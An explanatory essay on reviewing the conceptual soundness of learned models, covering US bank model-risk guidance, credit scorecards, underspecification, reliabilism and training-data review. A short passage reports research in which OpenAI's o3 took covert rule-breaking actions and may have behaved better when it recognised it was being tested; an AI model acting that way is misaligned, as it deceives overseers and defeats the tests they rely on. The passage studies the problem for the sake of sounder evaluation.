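# Design review for learned AI models whose internal logic is not written down

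## What a design review examines and what changes when a model is trained

A design review examines how and why a model's developers built it as they did. A model here is any quantitative method that turns input data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default, the position of a runway in a camera image, or the next word of a sentence. Design review is older than AI. Engineers, actuaries and bank risk departments have long asked whether a calculation rests on a defensible idea, separately from how often it is right. Banks, whose written version of the practice is unusually detailed, call the quality under review conceptual soundness. It covers a model's design, assumptions, data selection and construction. The validator who judges it is qualified, independent of the developers and able to require changes.

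When people write a model's formula, reviewers can read the theory behind it and challenge it. A learned model gets its behaviour from fitting parameters to data, so nobody has reasoned out its internal logic for reviewers to assess, and they have to examine other things.

### Soundness, outcomes and monitoring

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out the standard three elements of model validation in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. Evaluating conceptual soundness meant assessing the quality of the model's design and construction. Outcomes analysis compared the model's outputs with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checked whether new products, clients or market conditions had undermined the model since it went into use.

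Suppose a bank has a model that estimates the chance that a loan will default. Outcomes analysis checks whether about a tenth of the loans given a 10% chance actually defaulted. Monitoring repeats such checks after the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer. In a soundness review, reviewers examine why a past bankruptcy raises the estimate as much as it does, and whether the loans in the data resemble those the bank plans to make.

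That last inquiry is still needed when results are good, partly because results arrive late. The outcomes of five-year loans take five years to come in. Results also reflect the conditions at the time, and the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in benign times. A held-out test, which measures a model on data kept out of training but taken from the same source, does not correct this optimism because the held-out loans come from the same good years. Under the 2011 text, such tests were therefore not an acceptable substitute for back-testing, which compares forecasts with outcomes from a period that the developers had not used.

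SR 11-7 was written on the assumption that a model's theory would be documented. Developers were to document the "design, theory, and logic" of a model and support them with published research and industry practice. Validators were to compare the theory with alternatives, assess the choice of variables and check that the data represented the bank's portfolio. If they found deficiencies too severe to fix within the model's framework, the bank was to reject the model. Machine learning fitted this scheme badly. The agencies acknowledged in a 2021 request for information that a lack of explainability can inhibit managers' understanding of an AI approach's conceptual soundness, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins in *Continued Support for AI from the Financial Services Regulators*.

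### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the three elements. Conceptual soundness now involves assessing and documenting a model's design, "including key modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments, and data selection", together with its construction and developmental testing. SR 26-2 also lists testing during development as a form of outcomes analysis, so the two elements overlap. The same test can be used to score the model or as evidence for a particular design choice.

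The important change is a sentence stating that evaluating theoretical construction may matter for some models, but that interpretability measures or benchmarking "may be more practical for other models". Interpretability measures are methods for finding out what drives a model's outputs. Benchmarking means running another model, often a challenger model built for the purpose, on the same cases and comparing the answers.

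In using the word "practical", SR 26-2 concedes that nobody can usefully evaluate the theory of certain models, and it permits a validator to do something feasible instead. It does not claim that the feasible alternative proves as much, nor does it specify which models qualify, how faithful an interpretability measure has to be, or what agreement with a benchmark establishes. The older text placed benchmarking under ongoing monitoring and warned that a close match could give a bank "a false degree of comfort". The new text omits that warning, although two models fitted to the same flawed records can agree with each other and both be wrong.

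SR 26-2 applies to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. A footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions towards a goal, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". General expectations about risk management still apply to these tools, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out in *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners, followed in November. Even for models within its scope, the agencies state that non-compliance with SR 26-2 will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. At the same time, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997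 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which are the clearest example of models with a readable theory.

### A scorecard that a reviewer can read

Logistic regression is a common choice for predicting default. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, give it as their example of a method that suits a yes-or-no outcome. Consider a scorecard with four variables, whose coefficients are invented here for illustration:

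ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.8 + 0.03·D + 0.01·U − 0.01·Y + 0.5·B

Here p is the probability of default, D the borrower's debt-to-income ratio in per cent, U the percentage of available revolving credit in use, Y annual income in thousands of dollars and B the number of past bankruptcies. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of default. For an applicant with D = 20, U = 50, Y = 60 and no bankruptcy, it equals −1.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.6 = −1.3, a probability of about 21%. One bankruptcy would add 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65 and raises this applicant's probability to 31%.

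A reviewer can object to this model without seeing any data on defaults. Income enters as a linear term, so an extra $10,000 cuts the odds of default by about a tenth whether the borrower earns $25,000 or $240,000. That is hard to believe, and the reviewer might ask for the logarithm of income instead. The terms are added together, so heavy use of credit multiplies the odds by the same factor for a rich borrower as for a poor one. Loan length is left out, so a five-year loan gets the same estimate as a three-year loan to the same person. The coefficients are constant, which assumes that the relation between debt and default will be the same in the next recession as it was in the sample.

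The usual fitting method also assumes that, given the inputs, one borrower's default is independent of another's, which would be false if a large local employer closed. Sudjianto and Zhang ask developers to state such assumptions and test them against the data. Some of the reviewer's objections may prove wrong. For example, a straight line in income may do no harm over the range of incomes the bank sees. But the reviewer can see each assumption, and someone at the bank has to defend it.

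### How training sets the numbers

The scorecard is partly learned. People chose the four variables and the form of the equation, and a fitting procedure found the five numbers. Most modern AI uses the same procedure on a larger scale.

Training begins with data, in this case a table with one row for each past loan. Each row has a label, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if the borrower repaid. Labels are often proxies. For example, a lender cares about how much money it loses, but this label records only whether the borrower defaulted.

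Reviewers next examine the objective, the quantity that training minimises or maximises. Default models usually use log loss, which equals −ln(p) when the borrower defaults and −ln(1 − p) when the borrower repays, where p is the estimated probability of default. For the applicant with a 21% estimate, the loss is about 0.24 if they repay and 1.54 if they default. Training searches for the coefficients with the lowest average loss over all the rows.

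Gradient descent is the standard way to look for them. The computer starts from arbitrary coefficients, works out which small change to each would reduce the loss, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. In logistic regression, the error on one loan is p minus the label, and each coefficient moves against the error in proportion to the size of its input. If the 21% applicant repays, the error is +0.21 and every coefficient attached to a positive input drops slightly. If the applicant defaults, the error is −0.79 and those coefficients rise by a larger amount. After many passes, the increases and decreases balance out. The coefficient of 0.03 for each point of debt-to-income ratio is a result of this process, and nobody chose it.

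Developers choose the architecture and hyperparameters before training sets the parameters. The architecture is the model's fixed form, such as a weighted sum, a collection of decision trees or a neural network. Hyperparameters are settings such as the size of each training step (the learning rate) or the depth of a tree.

Large language models are trained in several stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network on a vast body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The right answer is the token that comes next in the text, so the data needs no separate labels. Further training on sample dialogues teaches the network to follow instructions. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer grades them and training makes highly graded answers more likely. The scorer may be a program that checks the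 result, or a reward model trained on human or AI judgements of quality.

### The same job without the equation

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, gave the same lending task to both kinds of system. They used about 396,000 loans issued between 2007 and 2016 on the platform LendingClub. Each loan had 21 inputs and a label showing whether it was fully repaid or defaulted.

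Their conventional model used boosted trees. A decision tree sorts loans through yes-or-no questions, such as whether the debt-to-income ratio is above 18, until each loan reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Boosting builds the trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up the numbers from the leaves that a loan reaches. AlMarri and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 trees of 63 leaves each, with a rule to stop early once results on validation data no longer improved. A model of the maximum size has 630,000 leaf values and almost as many questions, instead of five coefficients.

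A reviewer can still read the label, the objective, the hyperparameters and the reasons for dropping five fields, among them the borrower's address and the date of the loan. The inputs include the interest rate and the loan grade, which LendingClub set after its own assessment of the borrower, so a reviewer can ask whether the trees partly reproduce an older credit model. But there is no longer a line that states how risk depends on income. That relation is spread over thousands of trees, its shape is fitted to the data, and it varies with the other 20 inputs. The paper calls this model transparent and interpretable, which is fair in comparison with a language model, but Sudjianto and Zhang put tree ensembles among the models that often need separate tools to explain them.

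The researchers used the language models without further training. They downloaded three models of seven to nine billion parameters, wrote out each loan as a list of names and values, and asked for a probability of repayment with a brief explanation. The prompt, a few lines of plain English, names the inputs but gives none of them a weight, though a reviewer could easily mistake it for the model's logic. The parameters were not fitted to loan data for this task, and no training objective referred to default. The models learned whatever they apply to debt and income from trillions of tokens of general text and from later tuning for other purposes.

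The written explanation that comes with each answer may not supply the missing theory. AlMarri and colleagues treated these explanations as unverified claims and compared them with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. The two often disagreed, and the models' ranking of the inputs also differed markedly from that of the trees. SHAP is also an estimate, calculated here on a sample of 250 loans, so a mismatch does not show which account is wrong. The models tested were small and dated from 2024, so their accuracy is weak evidence about current models. A reviewer would still have little to read in a newer model, and a larger one only adds parameters.

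At a US bank, SR 26-2 would cover the tree-based model but not the language model, even though both produce the same number for the same loan officer.

### Unwritten, too large or secret

People call all such models black boxes, which conflates three separate obstacles. The logic may be unwritten, meaning no person composed it and no rationale for it exists. It may be too large for anyone to follow from input to output. Or a vendor may keep it secret.

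A system's logic can be learned from data instead of written by a person, too large to follow, or kept secret, and any of these can occur without the others. The scorecard's coefficients are learned, but anyone can follow them in a minute. A payments system with 40,000 rules is too large to follow, even though people wrote every rule, often with a memo explaining it. A vendor's credit score may be a short equation that the vendor fully understands but will not disclose.

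Secrecy, size and unwritten logic need different remedies. Disclosure removes only secrecy. The developers of the three language models in the loan study had published the parameters, and the researchers ran the models on their own machines, but this solved neither of the other two problems. A smaller model solves the problem of size, and software that summarises a large model partly solves it. Unwritten logic is the hardest to remedy. A reviewer with every parameter and unlimited time could trace how the calculation treats income but would find no reason why it should treat it that way, because training selected that treatment for lowering the loss. The reviewer then has to supply a reason or conclude that there isn't one.

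What a reviewer can examine in place of the missing theory comes down to these substitutes:

- the training data, including the labels and the cases that never entered the table
- the objective, whether a loss function or a reward
- the architecture and hyperparameters, with the developers' grounds for choosing them
- an inherently interpretable model, simple enough for a person to read in full, used instead of the opaque one
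- post-hoc explanations of a finished model's outputs, such as SHAP and LIME
- evidence from inside a neural network, which researchers obtain by identifying its internal computations and intervening on them
- the developer's documents, on which a bank that buys its model from a vendor may largely depend
- the process that produced the model, with planned checks on data handling, training and verification of the kind that aviation calls learning assurance

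## What a substitute for reviewing a model's theory must show

A reviewer who accepts one of these substitutes gives up claims that extend beyond the recorded cases. The scorecard's equation came with such claims about borrowers, for instance that heavy debt makes repayment harder. That claim can be true or false of people who never appeared in the bank's records, while a history of accurate predictions covers only the cases in it.

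### What a theory adds to past accuracy

The economists Davies and Sankar (2026) work out how much it helps to know why something works in *The value of conceptual knowledge*. Their example is a farmer with two fertilisers. If he knows only that each helps his crops, he learns nothing about one from a trial of the other. If he knows that both supply nitrogen, he can apply them together, measure the shared effect and infer most of what each one does.

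In their model the two effects each have variance σ² before the trial and correlation ρ, and the trial has noise of variance σᵤ². The best single trial then cuts the average variance by

(1 + ρ)²σ⁴ / 2[(1 + ρ)σ² + σᵤ²]

while a farmer who knows of no link achieves σ⁴ / 2(σ² + σᵤ²). With both variances set to 1 and a correlation of 0.8 (values chosen here for illustration), knowing about nitrogen raises the reduction from 25% to 58%.

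Davies and Sankar also prove that this advantage vanishes with unlimited observations. That result is less useful to a bank than to the farmer in the model, who can try any mixture he likes. A bank has only past loans to test on, and these may include none from a recession. A reviewer with some idea of why people default can at least say how a recession should change the estimates, and can use that idea to choose where to test first, such as in towns where a large employer closed.

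A theory also helps reviewers catch right answers reached for the wrong reasons. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Relying on the ink improves the network's score on held-out photographs because they have the same ink on them. In use, however, the network is supposed to help with the diagnosis before a doctor has marked the lesion. A reviewer who knows that the ink reflects a doctor's opinion can reject the model however well it scores.

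Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a worse case. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from other people. Its AUC was 0.954, meaning that given a random photograph from each group, the network ranks the criminal's higher about 95% of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained, accuracy fell to 48%. This suggests that the network had found some real pattern in the original photographs and not a fluke of fitting, but it doesn't show what the pattern is. Durán, a philosopher, holds that these results still give nobody a reason to believe that a stranger is a criminal because of his face. A reviewer would ask how the curve of a mouth could lead to a conviction and, finding no answer, would look for other differences between the two sets of photographs.

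### Three questions for any substitute

Anything that stands in for a theory has to do some of this work. Reviewers can put three questions to it:

1. Does the thing under review determine how the model behaves?
2. Is it a true account of this particular model?
3. Would it have looked different if the model had been unsound?

The prompt in the loan study does poorly on determination because it gave the inputs no weights. Truth is a separate requirement. A developer may write an accurate report on a model and then retrain the model on newer data, so the report no longer describes the model the bank uses. The language models' explanations of their own estimates may have been untrue from the start.

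The question about unsound models is the easiest to forget because accurate, relevant evidence can still be useless. For example, a validator might check that the developers documented their choice of variables, but nearly all developers do, including those who chose badly, so the check does little to distinguish sound models from unsound ones.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are unsound, and two reviews each pass 95% of the sound models. The lenient review also passes 80% of the unsound models, while the thorough one passes only 20% of them.

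| Review | Sound models passed | Unsound models passed | Chance that a passed model is unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 760 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 160/920, about 17% |
| Searching | 760 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 40/800, or 5% |

A pass from the lenient review lowers the chance of unsoundness only from 20% to about 17%, which hardly justifies paying a validator, even though both reviews pass 95% of sound models. By Bayes' rule, the odds of unsoundness after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the pass rate for unsound models to the pass rate for sound ones. That gives 0.25 × 0.80/0.95 = 0.21 for the lenient review and 0.25 × 0.20/0.95 = 0.05 for the searching one.

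The chance that a model is unsound after passing review also depends on how many models were unsound beforehand. If half were, a model that passed the searching review would still have about a 17% chance of being unsound. A bank will seldom know any of these figures. It could estimate how many unsound models its review lets through by having someone build deliberately faulty models and mixing them with real ones, though this would only cover the kinds of fault that someone thought of.

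### The argument that accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think the demand for a theory is misplaced. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine, at least, should not insist on one. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes involved. Doctors know far fewer, and have always used treatments nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still unsure why it stabilises mood.

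His next premise is that a plausible theory can do harm where causal knowledge is this patchy. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they expected that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was false. Researchers also stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinyl palmitate early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than those who did not.

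London adds that testing can show how accurate a model is even if no one can explain how it works, and that a less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary follow-up tests. He concludes that a general preference for explainable models in medicine is unwarranted and could lead to deaths. The argument about lost accuracy holds only if explainable models are less accurate, and for many tasks a simple model may be just as accurate.

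The history of drugs shows that people can reasonably rely on something they cannot explain, but it gives weaker support for relying on learned models. A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so it can show that a drug caused an improvement, whereas a held-out test shows only that a model's outputs match the labels. Trial results can also stay valid for longer, because every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule and human physiology changes little from one decade to the next, but developers retrain models and credit markets can change within months.

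London's recommendations meet some of these objections. He wants regulators to limit a model to the tasks it has been tested on. Developers should try it on several data sets and look for conditions in which its accuracy breaks down, and trials should measure its effect on patients before hospitals adopt it. He also wants the data to suit the decision. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. In London's view, the network was right about who dies under normal care and would be dangerous only if a hospital used it to decide who needs intensive care.

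That seems correct, but a reviewer must know how hospitals treat asthmatic patients to draw the distinction. London's approach does without a theory of the model's inner workings, but it still depends on an account of how the data arose. Similarly, a reviewer at a bank would need to know which applicants the old credit policy turned away.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give a more general argument. They were writing about computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics, and their reasoning runs as follows:

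1. A simulation takes more steps than any person could follow and check.
2. If people had to check every step before they were justified in believing a result, nobody could justifiably believe a simulation.
3. Justification can come from somewhere else. A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs.
4. Researchers can establish that a simulation is reliable from outside, without tracing its steps.

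The third premise is process reliabilism, a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine, which makes it likely that the next cup will be good. Durán and Formanek call their version computational reliabilism. They name four outside sources of reliability: verification and validation, agreement between differently built models, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge. Unlike Goldman, they require anyone who relies on a source to give reasons for thinking that the source is itself reliable, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

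Much of this is weaker for a learned model. Verification checks that a program correctly implements a mathematical model. An epidemic simulation has such a model, with equations for how infection spreads. A boosted-tree credit model doesn't start from equations for how borrowers behave, so verification can confirm little more than that the training software ran properly.

Agreement between models is also somewhat weaker evidence when their assumptions are not written down. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and another that treated whole populations as groups. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would fall ill. The researchers could trace the difference to the second simulation's assumption that people within a group mix evenly, because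 somebody had written that assumption into it. If two neural networks trained on the same loan data disagree, there may be no such assumption to find.

Durán later extended the idea to machine learning, and his treatment of the face classifier shows that he does not think accuracy is enough. His grounds for calling an algorithm reliable include its technical performance, sound scientific practice in building and using it, and the scrutiny of expert communities. He compares this to trust in a microscope, which rests partly on the laws of optics that its makers used. A theory of the subject therefore still counts in a model's favour. Computational reliabilism gives up the requirement to trace the calculation, but even that may be too much to give up. *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) includes the difficulty that an artefact's reliability may depend indispensably on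 its internal features.

### Reliable for which cases?

A process is reliable only over some class of cases, and philosophers have long disagreed about how to choose that class. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* gives the example of someone who sees a maple tree. Eyesight in general is fairly reliable, recognising a maple by its distinctive leaves is much more reliable, and identifying a tree behind an obstruction is generally unreliable. A single act of looking can belong to all three classes, for instance when the obstruction is transparent.

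The same thing happens with a credit model. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model correctly classifies 95% of 9,500 salaried applicants and 60% of 500 self-employed ones. Its overall accuracy is about 93%. When a self-employed plumber applies, the bank could quote either 93% or 60% as the model's accuracy, and both would be true. It could also narrow the class to self-employed plumbers who moved house last year, but it may have seen only two such applicants.

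*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises this problem for a doctor and a machine learning system that disagree about a diagnosis. Computational reliabilism seems to recommend following whichever is more reliable, but which is more reliable can depend on the level at which they are compared. The paper therefore concludes that reliability cannot yet settle the dispute.

A defender could reply that the right class consists of cases similar to the one at hand. I doubt anyone would object to that, but the defender would still need a standard of similarity.

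Two applicants may match on all 21 inputs even though one works for a firm that is about to close. Deciding which differences matter requires at least a rough theory of why people default.

*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model can fail to give its users knowledge. It compares such failures to Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified belief that is true by accident, such as a person who reads the right time from a stopped clock. The paper connects this kind of luck with robustness, a model's ability to stay accurate when its inputs change. A correct diagnosis from a photograph is partly luck if a slightly different photograph would have produced a wrong one.

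### One training recipe, many models

D'Amour and colleagues found that luck also affects which model training produces. They call a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The held-out test can show that the developers have one of these models, but not which one.

Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, and only that difference can be estimated from the early data. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.35 with D = 10 (values chosen here for illustration) both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, so they fit the first weeks equally well. Yet the standard equations put the peak at about 15% of the population infected at once in the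 first case and 36% in the second. More data from the same weeks would barely help. Epidemiologists can see from the theory which fact is missing, so they bring in outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

Neural networks rarely have such a clear remedy. To see how much they vary, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the starting parameters. They confirmed that the resulting models scored alike on held-out data, then gave them stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular weakness.

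Researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on stress tests like this one. Even on ordinary images, two copies gave different answers about 16% of the time. If these were credit models, the seed would decide the outcome for many applicants, and the bank's accuracy figures would not reveal it.

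The medical results were less dramatic. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test, by more than sampling error would readily explain. For skin conditions, chance could account for most of the extra variation between skin types. The researchers also trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and adapted each one 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation between their gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

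Readable models can have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, using different representatives from clusters of closely related genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. Although the coefficients were readable, the data were not enough to determine which variants should have them.

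These results show that a training recipe only partly determines a model's behaviour. All the ResNet copies did badly on pixelated images, which a reviewer could have predicted after noticing that the training data contained few of them. But the recipe did not determine how badly each copy did, so approving the recipe does not amount to approving every model it produces. A bank that retrains its model every quarter therefore has to examine the new model each time.

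The experiments are dated, because the largest BERT model had 340 million parameters and current language models are far bigger. Even then, greater scale did not consistently reduce variation. A larger image model that the researchers tested varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast. In 2021 a group led by Google researchers released 25 copies of a smaller BERT model, each trained with a different seed, so that others could check whether a finding applied to the training recipe or only to one copy. Repeating this with a frontier model would mean paying to train it many times, and reviewers of such models usually have only one copy to study.

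### Models that can recognise a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in the test as in use. A row in a table of loans doesn't show whether it comes from a validator or a real applicant, but a written task often contains signs that it is a test. A language model can detect these signs, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the training cut the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened this awareness and more common when they weakened it. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the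 model recognising the tests.

This kind of class is awkward for a reliabilist. The model may be reliable on every case a tester writes but less reliable on the cases that matter, because it behaves differently when a case looks like a test. More tests of the same kind won't help, because a sound model and one that behaves well only when tested would both pass them. Testers can make their cases more like real use, or they can sample real use, but sampling may reveal the fault only after people have begun to rely on the model.

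## Reviewing the training data

A language model may behave differently when it detects a test, but its training data stays the same whoever examines it. The choice of data shapes the model's outputs much as assumptions shape the results of a formula, so a reviewer can ask the developers to defend that choice as they would an equation.

Reviewing the composition of training data is separate from checking it for errors. To check for errors, a validator looks for wrong records, such as an income with an extra zero or a repaid loan marked as a default. To review composition, the validator assumes every record is correct and asks why the table contains these loans and not others. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and OCC list data quality and data relevance separately, and a table can do well on one and badly on the other.

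### The assumption behind each choice

Suppose a bank trains a default model on 50,000 loans that it made in 2012 or later and that had ended by December 2019. Relying on those years assumes stability, just as the scorecard's constant coefficients do. US unemployment fell almost continuously over the period, so the data include no recession and reviewers cannot use them to test that assumption. Going back to 2007 would add a recession, but also loan products that the bank may no longer sell.

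The rule for including a loan determines which population the model describes. Here the table includes only finished loans, so a five-year loan from 2018 appears only if the borrower defaulted or paid early. Suppose that of 1,000 such loans, 60 have defaulted, 140 were paid early and 800 are still being repaid. The default rate in the table is 60 out of 200, or 30%, although only 6% of the 1,000 loans have defaulted so far. An error check would find nothing wrong with any of the 200 records. The LendingClub loans described earlier are all labeled either fully repaid or defaulted, so a reviewer would want to know what happened to loans that were still running.

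The bank also has no outcomes for people it turned away, so accepted applicants stand in for rejected ones. This is harmless only if

P(default | recorded inputs, accepted) = P(default | recorded inputs)

which holds when the old decisions depended on nothing except the recorded inputs. Loan officers often know more than that. Imagine that 1,000 people with a recent bankruptcy applied, and officers lent to the 100 who gave a convincing account of it. If 12 of those defaulted, the model learns a rate of 12%. If 40% of the other 900 would have defaulted, the rate for the whole group is about 37%, and a bank that replaces its officers with the model will lend to all of them on terms meant for the best tenth. A held-out test gives no warning because the held-out loans also went to people whom the officers had picked. The bank can look for credit records showing how rejected applicants fared with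 other lenders, or lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and accept the losses.

For a language model, developers make most of these decisions by choosing filters. They start from a copy of much of the public web and remove duplicates, spam, unwanted languages and offensive pages. With each filter, they assume that the model can do without the text it removes. For example, a filter that drops pages with sexual words may also drop advice on contraception, and a reviewer couldn't tell from the remaining text that the advice was missing.

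What the label records is a choice about data too, but it is easier to judge together with the objective.

### Datasheets and the reviewer's steps

Many of reviewers' standard questions come from *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), in which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that people who create a data set should publish a document describing it. The questions are grouped under motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while there was still time to change the plan, and did not intend them as a checklist. Two of the questions, which *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reproduces, bear directly on soundness: whether the creators kept the raw data as well as the cleaned version, and whether anything about the data's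 composition or collection might affect later uses.

A datasheet gives a reviewer the facts but leaves the judgement to be made. For the loan table, a validator could proceed as follows:

1. Write down whom the model will be used on, for example everyone who applies for a personal loan next year.
2. Trace how someone gets from that population into the table, and count how many people drop out at each stage.
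3. State the assumption under which each loss does no harm.
4. Compare the table with recent applications on whatever both record, such as region, loan length and type of employment.
5. Test the assumptions that the data can test, for instance by retraining without the earliest years and checking how far the estimates move.
6. Where an assumption fails, have the bank collect more data or restrict the model's use.

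The second step requires a record of how the data was collected and processed, and public data sets often lack one. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that creators documented intended uses most fully and collection and processing least, often giving no information on either of the latter. A bank can ask its own staff about its loan data, but it may never receive the data used to develop a vendor's model, although the Federal Reserve and OCC consider understanding that data sound practice.

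### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The provider describes the model and its data in general terms, lists the data sources, and explains certain processing steps. It names its large public data sets and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content scraped. It also states whether it trained on users' conversations and which other AI models generated text for training.

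A reviewer could learn something from these answers about the languages covered, the date of the latest material and the dependence on other companies' models, but little about proportions. The form has three bands for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Providers need not disclose the exact mix of sources. The processing section covers copyright and illegal content but expressly excludes selection meant to make a model more capable, so much of the filtering stays private. The Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, and weighed this against protecting trade secrets.

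Few companies were quick to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five in an exhaustive search up to 12 January 2026, and noted that many major providers had released updated models without one. Enforcement began only in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

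### Fifty thousand loans and ten trillion tokens

A validator could read nearly all of the loan table. At five minutes a loan, one person could review 50,000 loans in two to three working years, and a small team could do it in several months. Ten trillion tokens of training text are roughly 7.5 trillion English words, which would take one person about 57,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without sleep.

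A random sample can miss a problem that affects many records in a large dataset. If a sample of 3,000 records contains no example of some problem, a reviewer can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 0.1% of the records. That is at most 50 loans in the loan table, but it could be 10 million pages in a corpus of 10 billion web pages. Software can count languages and dates or search every page for a phrase, but only if someone has thought to search for that phrase.

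The bank can also check the table against its list of applicants. No such list exists for the text that a general-purpose model should be trained on, so a reviewer can only start from a particular use, such as advising tenants in Welsh, and ask how much of the corpus is relevant to it.

### Tracing an output back to its data

Since reviewers cannot read everything, they would like to know which training examples matter most to a given output. Methods of data attribution try to estimate this. The best known is the influence function, which Koh and Liang took from statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). It estimates how the loss on one test case would change if the developers removed one training example z and trained again:

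change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on each parameter. The Hessian, H, is a matrix describing how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse converts the pull into the distance the parameters would move. The gradient for the test case converts that movement into a change in loss. A positive result means removing the example would make the model worse on the test case.

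A model with one parameter illustrates how accurate the approximation is. The model gives every borrower the same chance of default, θ, and is fitted to 50 loans, 5 of which defaulted, by minimising the average of ½(θ − label)². The best value of θ is 10%, and H equals 1. For a loan that defaulted, the gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower θ by 0.9/50, to 8.2%. Refitting gives 4/49, or 8.16%. If the bank removes all five defaults, adding up the predicted changes puts θ at 1%, but refitting gives zero. The formula is most accurate for small changes, while a reviewer often wants to know about large ones, such as removing a whole year of loans.

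The amount of computation rises steeply with the size of the model. The scorecard's Hessian has 25 entries. For a model of 7 billion parameters it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹, so researchers approximate it instead of building it. They also need a gradient for every training example they want to compare. Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic nevertheless applied one such approximation to language models of up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

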